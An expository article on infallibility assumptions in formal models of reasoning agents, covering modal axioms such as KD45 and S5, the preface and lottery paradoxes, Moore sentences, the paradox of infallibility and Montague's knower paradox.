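# Infallibility assumptions in formal models of reasoning agents, and how they can be weakened

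## What it means to assume that an agent never errs

A formal model of a reasoning agent describes mathematically what the agent believes and which laws its beliefs obey. The agent can represent a person, a computer program or a mathematical theory, whose "beliefs" are the sentences it proves. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists all build such models, and most of the models assume that the agent is infallible in some respect. For example, the agent may believe only truths, or always know what it believes.

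In *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, Alan Turing (1947) said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that several mathematical theorems amount to almost exactly that. He described a theorem that, for certain logical systems, no machine can sort the provable formulas from the unprovable ones with certainty, so a machine built to do this must sometimes give no answer. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report, he credited results of this kind to Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and himself.

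Turing replied that these theorems bind only a machine that must never give a wrong answer. Human mathematicians also blunder when they try new methods, and nobody blames them for it. His example was the young Gauss, who wrote down 483 at once when his teacher set the sum 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54, presumably by using the shortcut for evenly spaced numbers. If one term in a later sum broke the pattern, with 112 in place of 111, Gauss might apply the shortcut and get it wrong, while slower children adding term by term would get it right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, Turing concluded that once mistakes are possible, Gödel's theorem has no bearing on whether machines can be intelligent. The theorems show only that a machine that never errs must leave some questions unanswered, and counting this as a lack of intelligence requires a further judgement.

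Turing used "infallible" to mean giving no wrong answers. In formal models of agents, the word can cover at least five different assumptions, and separating them takes a little notation.

### Sentences, worlds and credences

The simplest model of a reasoner is the set of sentences it believes. In *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, Bolander (2003) uses the example of a robot that is in a room with three blocks and stores sentences such as "the black block is on the floor" and "the dotted block is on the black block". If φ and ψ are sentences, ¬φ means "not φ" and φ→ψ means "if φ then ψ". Bφ means that the agent believes φ, and Kφ means that it knows φ. B and K are operators here, so putting either one in front of a sentence makes a new sentence. Operators can be nested, so B¬Bφ means that the agent believes that it does not believe φ.

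A set of sentences can contain any sentences at all, so the modeller adds laws to constrain it. In the puzzle book *Forever Undecided*, the logician Raymond Smullyan starts with a "reasoner of type 1". This reasoner believes every tautology (a sentence true by its logical form alone, such as "it is raining or it is not"), and if it believes φ and φ→ψ, it also believes ψ.

Possible worlds are a second way to represent the same thing. Each point is a way things could be, and an arrow runs from world *w* to world *v* if the agent, when in *w*, regards *v* as a way things might really be. The agent believes φ at *w* when φ is true at every world that an arrow from *w* leads to. For example, a robot might consider two worlds possible, with the black block on the floor in both and the white block on the floor in only one. It then believes that the black block is on the floor and has no opinion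 about whether the white one is.

Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the agent believes something. Credences must obey the axioms of probability, so an agent with credence 0.7 in rain tomorrow has credence 0.3 in no rain. In the worlds picture, each world has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the credence in φ is the total weight of the worlds where φ is true. The infallibility assumptions also apply to credences. The probability axioms already require perfect deduction, since a sentence never gets a lower credence than anything that logically implies it. Perfect self-knowledge would mean that an agent with credence 0.7 in rain has credence 1 that its credence in rain is 0.7.

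Most of the classical systems combine a few axioms from a short list. Each corresponds to a condition on the arrows, apart from axiom K, which holds whatever the arrows are. (The letter has nothing to do with the K of knowledge.)

| Axiom | Formula | Meaning | Condition on the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | B(φ→ψ)→(Bφ→Bψ) | The agent draws conclusions | None |
| D | Bφ→¬B¬φ | Consistency | Every world has an arrow to some world |
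| T | Bφ→φ | Accuracy | Every world has an arrow to itself |
| 4 | Bφ→BBφ | Positive introspection | Arrows from *w* to *v* and from *v* to *u* require one from *w* to *u* |
| 5 | ¬Bφ→B¬Bφ | Negative introspection | Arrows from *w* to *v* and from *w* to *u* require one from *v* to *u* |

All the systems also contain the rule of necessitation, under which the agent believes whatever the system proves. S4 consists of K, T and 4. S5 consists of K, T and 5, and axiom 4 then follows. KD45 consists of K, D, 4 and 5, with consistency (D) replacing accuracy (T). Holliday and Icard describe the usual practice of treating S5 as the logic of knowledge and KD45 as the logic of belief. But Jaakko Hintikka, whose book *Knowledge and Belief* founded much of the field, rejected negative introspection for knowledge and settled on S4, as Ahrenbach recounts in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024).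 The textbook *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) also singles out negative introspection as the most debatable of the axioms.

### Five assumptions

Accuracy is the assumption that everything the agent believes is true. It is hardly controversial for knowledge, because nobody can know a falsehood, but it is extreme for belief. Rieger (2015), in *Moore's Paradox, Introspection and Doxastic Logic*, does not require it even of an ideally rational agent, because misleading evidence can fool anyone.

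Consistency is a much weaker condition, requiring only that the agent never believes both φ and ¬φ. An accurate agent must be consistent, since φ and ¬φ cannot both be true. The converse does not hold. If someone moves the dotted block while the robot's camera is off, the robot's beliefs may remain consistent even though one of them is now false.

Perfect deduction, or closure under deduction, means that the agent believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs. Logicians call this logical omniscience. An agent can lack it even if all its beliefs are true. For example, a lorry driver may correctly believe that her lorry is three metres high and that nothing above two metres fits through the tunnel ahead, but fail to conclude that her lorry won't fit. Rieger defends the idealisation. He argues that a human who fails to believe some enormously long tautology falls short of rationality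 only in a pardonable way, and that a theory of ideal rationality may ignore the limits of human memory.

Correct introspection combines positive introspection, where an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ, with negative introspection, where an agent that does not believe φ believes that it does not. Bolander uses an example to show why a designer might want negative introspection. Someone adds a striped block to the room without telling the robot, then asks the robot to put the striped block on the dotted one. The robot should ask where the striped block is, but to do so it must recognize that it does not know. It may fail to recognize this even if every sentence in its store is true.

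In KD45 the agent can be wrong about blocks or the weather, but not about its own beliefs. Suppose it does not believe φ but believes that it does. By negative introspection, it also believes that it does not believe φ. These two beliefs contradict each other, which axiom D rules out. A similar argument, using positive introspection, shows that if the agent believes it does not believe φ, then it does not believe φ.

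An agent with self-attributed accuracy believes, for every φ, that if it believes φ, then φ is true. In symbols this is B(Bφ→φ), which is easy to confuse with accuracy itself, Bφ→φ. An agent can have either property without the other. A crank may be convinced that he is infallible and still have false beliefs, while a cautious witness may have only true beliefs without believing that they are all true. If the modeller makes accuracy an axiom, however, the agent has both properties, because the necessitation rule makes it believe every theorem, including the axiom. An S5 agent therefore knows that whatever it knows is true, which is one of the assumptions behind the knower paradox.

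### Why the standard believer cannot suspect itself

KD45 leaves out accuracy because real believers make mistakes, but a KD45 agent still rules out the possibility that it is mistaken. Negative introspection and closure are enough to prove B(Bφ→φ) for every sentence φ. The proof has two cases.

Suppose the agent believes φ.

1. Bφ, by assumption.
2. B(φ→(Bφ→φ)), because the sentence inside the brackets is a tautology.
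3. B(Bφ→φ), from lines 1 and 2 by closure.

Now suppose the agent does not believe φ.

1. ¬Bφ, by assumption.
2. B¬Bφ, by negative introspection.
3. B(¬Bφ→(Bφ→φ)), because the sentence inside the brackets is again a tautology: a conditional with a false "if" part is true.
4. B(Bφ→φ), from lines 2 and 3 by closure.

One of the two cases must hold, so the agent believes Bφ→φ for every φ. The proof does not use accuracy, consistency or positive introspection. An agent with negative introspection either believes φ, and so takes φ to be true, or is sure that it does not believe φ. In either case, it rules out the possibility that it believes φ falsely. Smullyan calls such an agent "conceited", and Rieger observes that the conceit follows from axiom 5 alone.

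Such an agent can be far from the truth, as a model with two worlds shows. In world *w*, the real one, the black block is on the table. In world *v* it is on the floor. The only arrows lead from *w* to *v* and from *v* to itself, and the model meets all the conditions for KD45. At *w* the agent considers only *v* possible, so it falsely believes that the block is on the floor. But *v* has an arrow to itself, so whatever the agent believes at *v* is true at *v*. Since *v* is the only world it considers possible, the agent at *w* believes of each of its beliefs that it is correct.

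A KD45 agent cannot even hold the vaguer belief that at least one of its beliefs is false. Steinsvold (2020), in *Some Formal Semantics for Epistemic Modesty*, proves this for the usual worlds semantics. The agent is consistent, so it considers at least one world possible. Because of its conceit, every world it considers possible has an arrow to itself, which means that the agent has no false beliefs there. The modest belief is therefore untrue at every world the agent considers possible, and the agent cannot hold it. Steinsvold regards this as a defect, given how often people have been wrong, and offers two other semantics in which a KD45 agent can hold the modest belief. Dekker (2024), in *KD45 with Propositional Quantifiers*, later proved the two semantics equivalent.

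The other remedy is to drop negative introspection. Take three worlds *w*, *v* and *u*, with the black block on the floor in *w* and *u* but not in *v*. Arrows lead from *w* to all three worlds, from *v* to *u*, and from *u* to itself. Consistency, closure and positive introspection still hold. At *w* everything the agent believes is true, because *w* has an arrow to itself. But the agent allows that it might be wrong, because it considers *v* possible, and at *v* it would falsely believe that the block is on the floor. It no longer has complete insight into its own ignorance, since at *w* it has no belief about whether the block is on the floor but cannot rule out that it has one.

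Rieger goes further and keeps only one introspective principle, that an agent which believes it lacks a belief does lack it. He shows that this is the weakest addition to consistency and closure that rules out beliefs of the form "it is raining and I do not believe that it is", which G. E. Moore made famous and which cannot be true once someone believes them. Positive introspection would also rule them out, but it is stronger than necessary. Neither principle implies conceit. This is a fairly strong case against the view that rationality requires negative introspection, and it gets stronger if the agent can form self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach argues that KD45 then becomes inconsistent by Löb's theorem, a result about what a theory can prove about its own reliability.

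### Knowledge as a partition

Negative introspection has stayed popular partly because, together with accuracy and positive introspection, it produces a very simple model of knowledge. Let P(*w*) be the set of worlds the agent considers possible at *w*. Accuracy means that *w* is in P(*w*). If *v* is in P(*w*), positive introspection makes P(*v*) a subset of P(*w*), and negative introspection makes P(*w*) a subset of P(*v*), so the two sets are equal. Any two such sets that share a world are therefore identical, so the sets divide the worlds into separate cells. The agent knows which cell it is in but can't distinguish between worlds within it.

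A warning light might tell a driver only whether the temperature is below freezing. If the possible temperatures are −5, −1, 3 and 8 degrees, the light partitions them into the cells {−5, −1} and {3, 8}. At −1, she knows that it is freezing, does not know that it is −1, and knows that she does not know it. Economists use partitions like this to model what a trader or a player in a game knows, and Gossner and Tsakas (2009), in *A reasoning approach to knowledge, introspection and unawareness*, describe the partition as the benchmark for a rational agent.

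According to Gossner and Tsakas, Dov Samet showed in 1990 that the cells also arise when a model starts from sentences, so the worlds picture is not what introduces them. A state is then just a list of which sentences are true, including sentences about what the agent knows. If known sentences are always true and both kinds of introspection hold, a partition of an ordinary state space describes the agent's knowledge equally well. To see why, say that the agent at state *s* considers state *t* possible if everything it knows at *s* is true at *t*. If it knows φ at *s*, it knows at *s* that it knows φ, so "the agent knows φ" is true at *t*. If it does not know φ at *s*, it knows that too, so "the agent does not know φ" is true at *t*. The agent therefore knows exactly the same things at *s* and at *t*, and states with the same knowledge form a cell.

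Partitions are convenient, but they cannot represent unawareness. Gossner and Tsakas mention a house buyer who has never considered the possibility of termites. He does not know whether there are termites, and he does not know that he does not know.

They also ask where introspection could come from if the modeller does not stipulate it. Call an agent conscious of a sentence if it either knows the sentence and knows that it does, or does not know it and knows that it does not. They prove that if an agent reasons well, is conscious of every plain fact about the world, and assumes that it is, then it is conscious of every sentence, including those about its own knowledge. This makes full introspection look less like a separate faculty, but the agent's assumption about itself has to be right. If it is wrong, they show, the agent is either unaware of something or deluded about what it knows.

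### Sentences about sentences

The operator B applies to one specific sentence at a time, so it cannot by itself express "I believe that some of my beliefs are false", which generalises over sentences without saying which. Steinsvold had to add special quantifiers over propositions to write it down. Bolander instead makes belief a predicate, a property that a sentence may have, as a number may be even. The modest belief can then be written using only ordinary logic: there is an *x* such that the agent believes *x* and *x* is not true. The drawback is that every sentence needs a name, because predicates apply to names.

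Gödel used numbers as names for sentences. If the symbol "0" is numbered 1 and "=" is numbered 2, the sentence "0=0" becomes the string 1, 2, 1, and its code number can be 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Any coding method works if a machine can compute the code from the sentence and the sentence from the code. If we write ⌜φ⌝ for the code number of φ, the predicate version of Bφ is B⌜φ⌝, and B⌜0=0⌝ is a claim about the number 90.

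Once sentences are coded as numbers, a theory of numbers can express claims about them. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms for zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus mathematical induction. It proves, for example, that 0 + *n* = *n* for every number *n*. Proofs are also strings of symbols, so they have codes. This lets us define a provability predicate in arithmetic, Prov(*x*), which means that some number codes a proof of the sentence with code *x*. Because "0=0" is provable, Peano arithmetic also proves Prov(⌜0=0⌝).

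The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* lists three conditions that this predicate meets, and each is familiar from the logic of belief:

- If the theory proves φ, it proves Prov(⌜φ⌝). This is necessitation.
- The theory proves that if φ→ψ and φ are both provable, so is ψ. This is closure.
- The theory proves that if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable. This is positive introspection, and checking it in full takes about a dozen pages.

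So Peano arithmetic behaves like an agent whose beliefs are its theorems. Such an agent is accurate if the theory is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Negative introspection is missing from the list because Peano arithmetic cannot have it. If the theory could prove of every unprovable sentence that it is unprovable, a machine could print the theorems in turn until either a given sentence φ or "φ is not provable" appeared. The machine could then sort the provable sentences from the unprovable ones, which Turing told his audience no machine can do.

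The remaining tool is the diagonal lemma, which supplies self-referential sentences. For any property F that the language can express, there is a sentence G such that the theory proves G ↔ F(⌜G⌝), where ↔ means "if and only if". The diagonal of a formula is the sentence that results from replacing the formula's variable with the formula's own code number. If A(*x*) is the formula "the diagonal of formula number *x* has property F", and G is the diagonal of A, then G means that the diagonal of A, which is G itself, has property F. With "is not provable" as F, the lemma gives Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability. With "is not known to the agent" as F, it gives the sentence used in the knower paradox.

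## Believing that one is sometimes wrong: the preface paradox and the paradox of infallibility

In 1965 the logician D. C. Makinson described an author who believes every claim in her new book. She found mistakes in each of her earlier books after publication, so she says in the preface that this one contains a mistake too. Both attitudes seem reasonable, but her beliefs cannot all be true, because if every claim in the book is true, the preface is wrong.

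The real trouble starts if her beliefs are closed under deduction. Take a book with only three claims, and write ∧ for "and".

1. Bs₁, Bs₂ and Bs₃, because the author believes each claim.
2. B¬(s₁∧s₂∧s₃), because she believes the preface.
3. B(s₁∧s₂∧s₃), from line 1 by closure.

She now believes a sentence and its negation, which violates consistency. Line 3 combines separate beliefs into a belief in their conjunction, a step philosophers call agglomeration. The argument does not use either kind of introspection or assume accuracy. It could not assume accuracy, because an author with the beliefs in lines 1 and 2 has at least one false belief whatever the facts are.

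This problem differs from the conceit of KD45 agents, which comes from negative introspection. The author's beliefs are inconsistent even without negative introspection, because she knows exactly which claims are in the book. If she had forgotten, she could consistently believe all three claims and also believe that the book contains an error, since for all she knows it contains a fourth claim.

### How likely is an error?

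Suppose the book has 100 claims, the author has credence 0.99 in each, and the claims are independent. Her credence that they are all true is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so she should have credence of about 0.63 that the book contains an error. With 459 claims, her credence that the book contains an error passes 0.99, so she should be at least as confident of that as of any single claim in the book.

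Her credence in the conjunction depends heavily on whether the claims are independent. If all 100 came from one source and were either all true or all false, it would be 0.99. If she were certain that exactly one was false, and each was equally likely to be the false one, it would be 0. This second case is a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, where the claims are "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on. In 1961 Henry Kyburg used lotteries to show that agglomeration conflicts with the rule that one may believe anything with a high enough probability. If the threshold is 0.99, an agent believes of each ticket that it will lose and also believes that one will win, so agglomeration again produces a contradiction.

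The preface paradox remains even without the rule that a probability above some threshold justifies belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* explains, the author can come to believe that her book contains an error just by reflecting on her past mistakes, her imperfect fact-checking and her resemblance to other authors who got things wrong.

### Three replies and their costs

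Kyburg gave up agglomeration. He thought that a rational agent must never believe a contradiction but may have many beliefs that cannot all be true. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) illustrates this with a race between three horses, in which the agent will bet against any particular horse although it believes that one of them will win. If the horses are evenly matched, the agent has credence 2/3 that the first will lose and 2/3 that the second will lose, but only 1/3 that both will. With a belief threshold of one half, it believes each claim but not their conjunction.

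A modeller who rejects agglomeration, the principle that an agent who believes two propositions also believes their conjunction, has to abandon the usual possible-worlds model of belief. In that model, an agent believes whatever is true at every world they consider possible. If two propositions are both true at all of those worlds, their conjunction is too, so the agent believes it.

Giving up agglomeration also makes it harder to explain why anyone should respond to an argument. Philosophers usually treat a few plausible claims that cannot all be true as a problem to solve, and a question in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is why they should bother if it can be rational to believe them all. Kyburg might answer that inconsistency is harmless when spread over a long book but not when concentrated in four sentences, but he would then need to say where the line is. Richard Foley argues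 in defence that belief and deduction are separate processes, and that only deduction needs to obey the conjunction rule. The author may work out what follows from her claims taken together without having to believe it. *Argument-based Belief in Topological Structures* (2017) shows that one formal framework can contain both processes.

A harder case for Kyburg, also from the encyclopedia, is a logic student who must pick out 100 truths from a list that contains only tautologies and contradictions. She believes each of her answers but also, modestly, that at least one is wrong. If one is wrong, it is a contradiction, and she believes it. If they are all right, their conjunction is a tautology, and she believes its negation, which is a contradiction. Either way she believes a single contradictory sentence, even without agglomeration.

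Another reply is to replace belief with credence. The author has credence 0.99 in each claim, 0.37 in all of them together and 0.63 in the preface, and these numbers obey the probability axioms. For an ordinary book, this is probably the best description of what she thinks. But she must also decide what to print and what to use as a premise, and her credences alone don't determine either choice. If she decides by a credence threshold, agglomeration fails again. Credences don't help the logic student either. The axioms give every tautology credence 1, so if all the student's answers are right, she must be certain that they all are. Modelling an agent who doubts her own logic or discounts her own credences requires more than the probability axioms.

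John Pollock defended the remaining option, that the author should not believe the preface. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) reports his reason for treating books and lotteries differently. In a lottery, the claims that individual tickets will lose count against each other. Once the agent learns that ticket 1 has lost, the probability that ticket 2 will lose falls from 99/100 to 98/99. The agent has no reason to favour any ticket, so it should not believe that any particular ticket will lose. In a book, the claims support each other, and confirming one makes an error less likely, so the author may keep them all and drop the preface.

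But this requires her to ignore good evidence. She remembers the errors in her earlier books, and in the example with 100 independent claims, an error is more likely than not. If her beliefs are closed, she must also believe that the book has no errors, although her credence in this is only 0.37. For a long book, that seems worse than giving up agglomeration.

### Admitting to a particular error

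The author does not say which of her claims is false. Admissions about a particular claim are much stranger, as in G. E. Moore's example "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did". Its form is p∧¬Bp. Such a sentence can easily be true, and anyone else could say it about Moore without any oddity. As *Moore's Paradox and the logic of belief* (2020) explains, Hintikka's solution was that the sentence is not a contradiction, but the claim that the speaker believes it is. In the notation of the standard axioms, the argument is short:

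1. B(p∧¬Bp), by assumption.
2. Bp and B¬Bp, from line 1 by closure.
3. BBp, from Bp by positive introspection.
4. B¬Bp and BBp together violate consistency.

In *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Yamada (2026) works out which assumptions are necessary. He calls a sentence unbelievable under a set of axioms if the agent cannot believe it at any world in any model of those axioms, and unknowable if the agent cannot believe it at any world where it is true. He thus treats knowledge as true belief.

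An agent cannot know the Moore sentence, even if closure is the only assumption about its beliefs. The sentence is true only if the agent does not believe p, but an agent that believes the sentence also believes p, by closure.

The Moore sentence, "p, and I do not believe p", is unbelievable only if we assume both consistency and some introspection. Without consistency, an agent can believe anything, even a contradiction. With consistency but no introspection, it can believe any sentence that is not itself contradictory, including the Moore sentence. Yamada's example has two worlds, *w* and *v*, with p true only at *v*. At *w* the agent considers only *v* possible, and at *v* it considers only *w* possible. So at *v* p is true, but the agent does not believe it. Since *v* is the only world the agent considers possible at *w*, it believes the Moore sentence at *w*.

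Adding negative introspection still does not rule out the Moore sentence, but adding positive introspection does. Yamada also shows that in KD45 every unbelievable sentence φ is equivalent to φ∧¬Bφ, so all of them are Moore sentences in a broad sense. He compares only the standard axioms, but Rieger's weaker principle, that an agent which believes it lacks a belief does lack it, also rules out the Moore sentence. *Moore's Paradox and the logic of belief* criticises this principle as ad hoc because, given closure, it amounts to just a ban on believing Moore sentences.

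The corresponding sentence for knowledge is "p, but nobody knows that p", and the argument about it assumes that whatever is known is true, instead of assuming introspection. If someone knew the whole sentence, they would know p and would also know that nobody knows p. Since known sentences are true, nobody would know p, which contradicts the fact that this person knows it. So if there is a truth that nobody knows, there is also a truth that nobody *can* know. *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* (2026) points out that people can still believe such sentences. Timothy Williamson regards the result as an embarrassment for philosophers who thought every truth was knowable, but not as a paradox.

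The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Moore sentences to defend the preface. A writer who says in her preface that her book contains an error means that either she falsely believes her first claim, or she falsely believes her second, and so on for every claim in the book. She cannot rationally believe any of these alternatives, but unbelievable sentences joined by "or" can form a believable one. For example, a person with no opinion about the number of stars can rationally believe that either it is even and she does not believe so, or it is odd and she does not believe so. Yamada proves that the same holds for "either p and I do not believe p, or q and I do not believe q", even in KD45.

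But these examples are about ignorance, while the author is admitting to an error. An agent can be sure that it is missing a truth when it believes neither p nor q, but an agent with closed and consistent beliefs cannot believe s₁, s₂ and also that one of them is false. The comparison helps explain why the preface sounds so much more sensible than a Moore sentence, though an author whose beliefs are closed would still be inconsistent.

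### The paradox of infallibility

In the preface paradox, the author's belief that she has made a mistake conflicts with her other beliefs. Rönnedal (2022), in *The Paradox of Infallibility*, describes a case where such a belief is paradoxical on its own. He calls someone infallible if everything she believes is true, and imagines a woman whose only belief is that she is not infallible.

Suppose she is infallible. Then her only belief, that she is not infallible, is true, so she is not infallible. Now suppose she is not infallible. Then at least one of her beliefs is false. It must be her only one, so she is infallible. Both suppositions lead to a contradiction. The argument does not need the diagonal lemma to produce a self-referential sentence, because "everything she believes" already includes her belief about herself.

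The same contradiction arises if she has thousands of other beliefs, all of them true. If any of her beliefs is false, it can only be the belief that she is fallible, which would then be true. Believing that one is fallible is therefore unproblematic only for someone who is wrong about something else.

Rönnedal considers five ways out. One is to accept that some contradictions are true, but he notes that even philosophers who do so need not accept this one. Another uses standard doxastic logic, in which an agent that is consistent and sure of each of its beliefs cannot believe that it is fallible. He objects that this logic describes perfectly rational agents, whereas many real people believe they are fallible.

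One could also argue that nobody can have just one belief, because any belief depends on a web of others. Rönnedal replies that this may be a fact about nature but is not a matter of logic. The proposal would fail anyway, since a web of true beliefs leads to the same contradiction.

One of the paper's reviewers suggested taking the derivation as a proof that such a person is impossible, as logicians do with the barber who shaves all and only the people who do not shave themselves. Rönnedal thinks such a person is possible mainly because we can apparently conceive of her, though he admits that this does not guarantee it. The reviewer's suggestion also has the strange consequence that what a person is able to think could depend on whether a shop is open. Suppose a woman believes that the corner shop is open and that she is fallible, and all her other beliefs are true. If the shop is shut, there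 is no problem. If it is open, the suggestion implies that she cannot believe she is fallible.

The paradox can also arise if an infallible person is defined as one who *could not* have a false belief. The original argument fails under this definition, because the woman might not be infallible even if all her actual beliefs are true. But Rönnedal shows that the argument works again for a woman who could not have had any belief except that she is not infallible.

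His preferred solution is to restrict the word "everything" in the definition. The argument applies "everything she believes is true" to her belief that she is not infallible, which contains a generalisation about everything she believes. He argues that we may not apply a generalisation over sentences to sentences that contain such generalisations. There is an independent reason for this restriction, since without it we would have to know whether "every proposition is true" is true before we could find out whether it is.

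Rönnedal accepts that the restriction will not satisfy anyone who wants "everything" to cover propositions of every kind. The restriction also weakens the notion of infallibility. The woman's only belief, that she is not infallible, now falls outside the definition, so she counts as infallible because she has no false beliefs of the kind it covers. Her belief is therefore false, which makes her an infallible person with a false belief. Most people who call God or an ideal observer infallible mean something stronger.

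### Beliefs that guarantee their own truth

A single belief can also be infallible. Willard-Kyle, in *Against the Doctrine of Infallibility* (2021), calls a proposition infallible for a person if she cannot believe it falsely. "I exist" is the classic example. A Moore sentence is the opposite case, because believing it makes it false. Infallibility in this sense requires no skill, since no one, not even an infant, can falsely believe a mathematical truth.

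The principle that a person may believe anything she knows to be infallible for her is appealing. Descartes seems to rely on it when he argues that he can be certain he exists. It also gives a plausible verdict in a case where a friendly demon makes a coin land whichever way you believe it will. You have no evidence that the coin will land heads, but you know that you will be right if you believe it, so believing it seems permissible.

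Willard-Kyle's counterexample starts from the idea that a low opinion of one of your beliefs makes that belief at least slightly worse. He calls a belief "besmirched" if there is anything wrong with it epistemically, however minor. Suppose you know that it is noon and have no reason to doubt it. If you come to believe that your belief about the time is besmirched, it becomes besmirched, so your new belief is guaranteed to be true. But you have damaged a perfectly good belief for no reason, and Willard-Kyle concludes that you should not have formed the new one.

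Willard-Kyle defines "besmirched" broadly, to cover any defect of any size, because this blocks several objections. Someone might reply that thinking a belief irrational does not make it irrational, or that it makes the belief worse without making it bad. Neither reply works if any defect counts. Others might say that the thought damages the person's beliefs as a whole and not the belief about the time. He answers that the example can then be about the whole system of beliefs.

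The principle is difficult to repair by adding an exception. If we exclude beliefs that help to make themselves true, we also exclude "I am thinking", one of the best examples of an infallible belief. If we exclude only beliefs that *cause* their own truth, we still exclude the belief about the coin, and we may fail to exclude the besmirched belief, because its link to its own truth is conceptual. We could instead require that the person would be wrong if she believed the opposite. This keeps "I exist" and excludes the besmirched belief, but it still doesn't permit the belief about the coin, because she would be right either way.

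The argument will not convince someone who thinks that only truth matters in a belief, because in the example you gain a true belief and lose none. Willard-Kyle recognises this conflict, and his argument depends on the judgement that it also matters how well our beliefs fit with our opinions about them. If he is right, a guarantee that a belief would be true is not always a good enough reason to hold it.

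Pavlovic and Pavlovic, in *From Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem to the completeness of bot beliefs* (2023), construct systems of belief that no later observation can refute. Their agents express beliefs in a universal language, such as a programming language, so a belief can be a program that makes predictions. They prove that even if the outcome of a process depends on what the agent believes, there is a belief whose predictions match the outcome it brings about. In one of their examples, a social network tells its first users that more than half of their friends have already joined. The claim is false at first but becomes true if enough people act on it.

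Despite this result, an agent cannot always predict correctly. For example, no prediction can be right about a machine that lights up if the agent predicts it will stay dark and stays dark if the agent predicts it will light up. If the beliefs are computer programs, the theorem still holds, but the "self-confirming" program for this machine runs forever without giving an answer. Turing's infallible machine also had to leave some questions unanswered.

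A second construction deals with beliefs that change over time. Consider a turnstile that is either locked or unlocked. For each state *x*, we want a program e(*x*) that predicts what the turnstile will do when someone inserts a coin or pushes it, and also predicts which program the agent will need next. The construction can be described in three steps:

1. Write a program Q that takes a program ℓ, a state *x* and an input *a*. Q works out the turnstile's response to *a* and its next state *x*′. It then outputs the response, together with a copy of ℓ that has ℓ's own text and *x*′ already filled in as its first two inputs.
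2. Let e(*x*) be Q with Q's own text and the state *x* filled in.
3. When e(*x*) runs on input *a*, it outputs the correct response and a copy of Q with Q's text and *x*′ filled in, which is exactly e(*x*′).

Each belief therefore predicts the next one, and no observation ever contradicts the sequence, even if the agent tests its beliefs at every step.

Pavlovic and Pavlovic's proof does not establish their suggestion that bots might acquire false beliefs in this way and never lose them. Q's predictions never fail because Q has to contain a complete description of how the turnstile works, which makes them correct. A belief of this kind could be false only about something that makes no difference to what the agent observes. The proof also shows only that such beliefs exist, and a bot that learns from experience might never find them. Pavlovic and Pavlovic acknowledge that they have tested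 their constructions only on toy examples.

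## The knower paradox: knowledge that is known to be true

In 1960 David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed that an agent's knowledge is not safe from the preface author's problem, even though nobody can know a falsehood. They were studying the puzzle of a teacher who promises her class a surprise exam next week. Jerzak (2017), in *Non-Classical Knowledge*, explains that they took her announcement to be partly about itself: either there will be an exam on a day you can't predict that morning, or you can't know what I am telling you now. Later writers kept only the second part.

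The knower paradox arises from the sentence "you do not know this sentence". If you knew it, it would be true, so you would not know it. You therefore do not know it. But that is what the sentence claims, so you have just followed a proof that it is true. Following a proof is normally enough for knowledge, so you also know it. Bolander notes that other people can know this sentence about you without contradiction.

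### Montague's theorem

In 1963 Montague turned the argument into a theorem about knowledge predicates. Take Peano arithmetic and add a predicate K, so that K⌜φ⌝ means that the agent knows φ. Then make two assumptions:

- Accuracy: K⌜φ⌝→φ, for every sentence φ.
- Necessitation: if the theory proves φ, it also proves K⌜φ⌝.

The resulting theory is inconsistent. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence G that is equivalent to "the agent does not know G", and the proof takes seven lines:

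1. G ↔ ¬K⌜G⌝, by the diagonal lemma.
2. K⌜G⌝→G, by accuracy.
3. K⌜G⌝→¬K⌜G⌝, from lines 1 and 2.
4. ¬K⌜G⌝, because line 3 shows that K⌜G⌝ would refute itself.
5. G, from lines 1 and 4.
6. K⌜G⌝, from line 5 by necessitation.
7. Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other.

The proof does not assume closure or either kind of introspection. Nor does it assume that the agent knows every truth, since necessitation applies only to theorems. But line 5 is a theorem only because accuracy is one of the axioms. Necessitation therefore gives the agent knowledge of everything that follows from its own accuracy, as well as knowledge of arithmetic.

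### What if the agent knows less?

The 1960 version does not assume necessitation, so the agent need not know every theorem of the theory that describes it. Its assumptions are accuracy, self-attributed accuracy (K⌜K⌜φ⌝→φ⌝ for every φ), and a form of closure (if Peano arithmetic proves φ→ψ and the agent knows φ, then it knows ψ).

Kaplan and Montague used a sentence equivalent to "the agent knows that this sentence is false", but G works too. The first step is to show that arithmetic proves (K⌜G⌝→G)→G. Suppose that K⌜G⌝→G. If the agent knew G, then G would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know G, and this is equivalent to G. The rest is short:

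1. K⌜K⌜G⌝→G⌝, by self-attributed accuracy.
2. K⌜G⌝, from line 1 by closure.
3. G, from line 2 by accuracy.
4. ¬K⌜G⌝, from line 3, because G is equivalent to it.
5. Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other.

The agent draws its conclusion from a single premise. Jerzak points out that the preface and lottery paradoxes therefore give no reason to reject single-premise closure, since they only cast doubt on combining several beliefs into one.

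Accuracy and closure alone do not lead to a contradiction, because an agent whose knowledge consists of the theorems of Peano arithmetic satisfies both. For this agent, K⌜φ⌝ means that Peano arithmetic proves φ, and G is Gödel's sentence, which is true but unprovable. The agent is accurate about G, but it does not know K⌜G⌝→G. If Peano arithmetic proved K⌜G⌝→G, it would also prove G, by the argument above. Montague's necessitation rule also fails, because a theory that has this agent's accuracy as an axiom proves G, which the agent does not know.

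According to Jerzak, nobody seriously considers giving up accuracy, so the debate has been about the other two assumptions. Maitzen rejects closure. Cross defends it and rejects self-attributed accuracy, and Uzquiano replies that closure may be at fault. Both options are hard to accept, because the closure step is a short argument that any patient reasoner can follow, and if philosophers know that knowledge implies truth, an ideal agent should be able to know it too.

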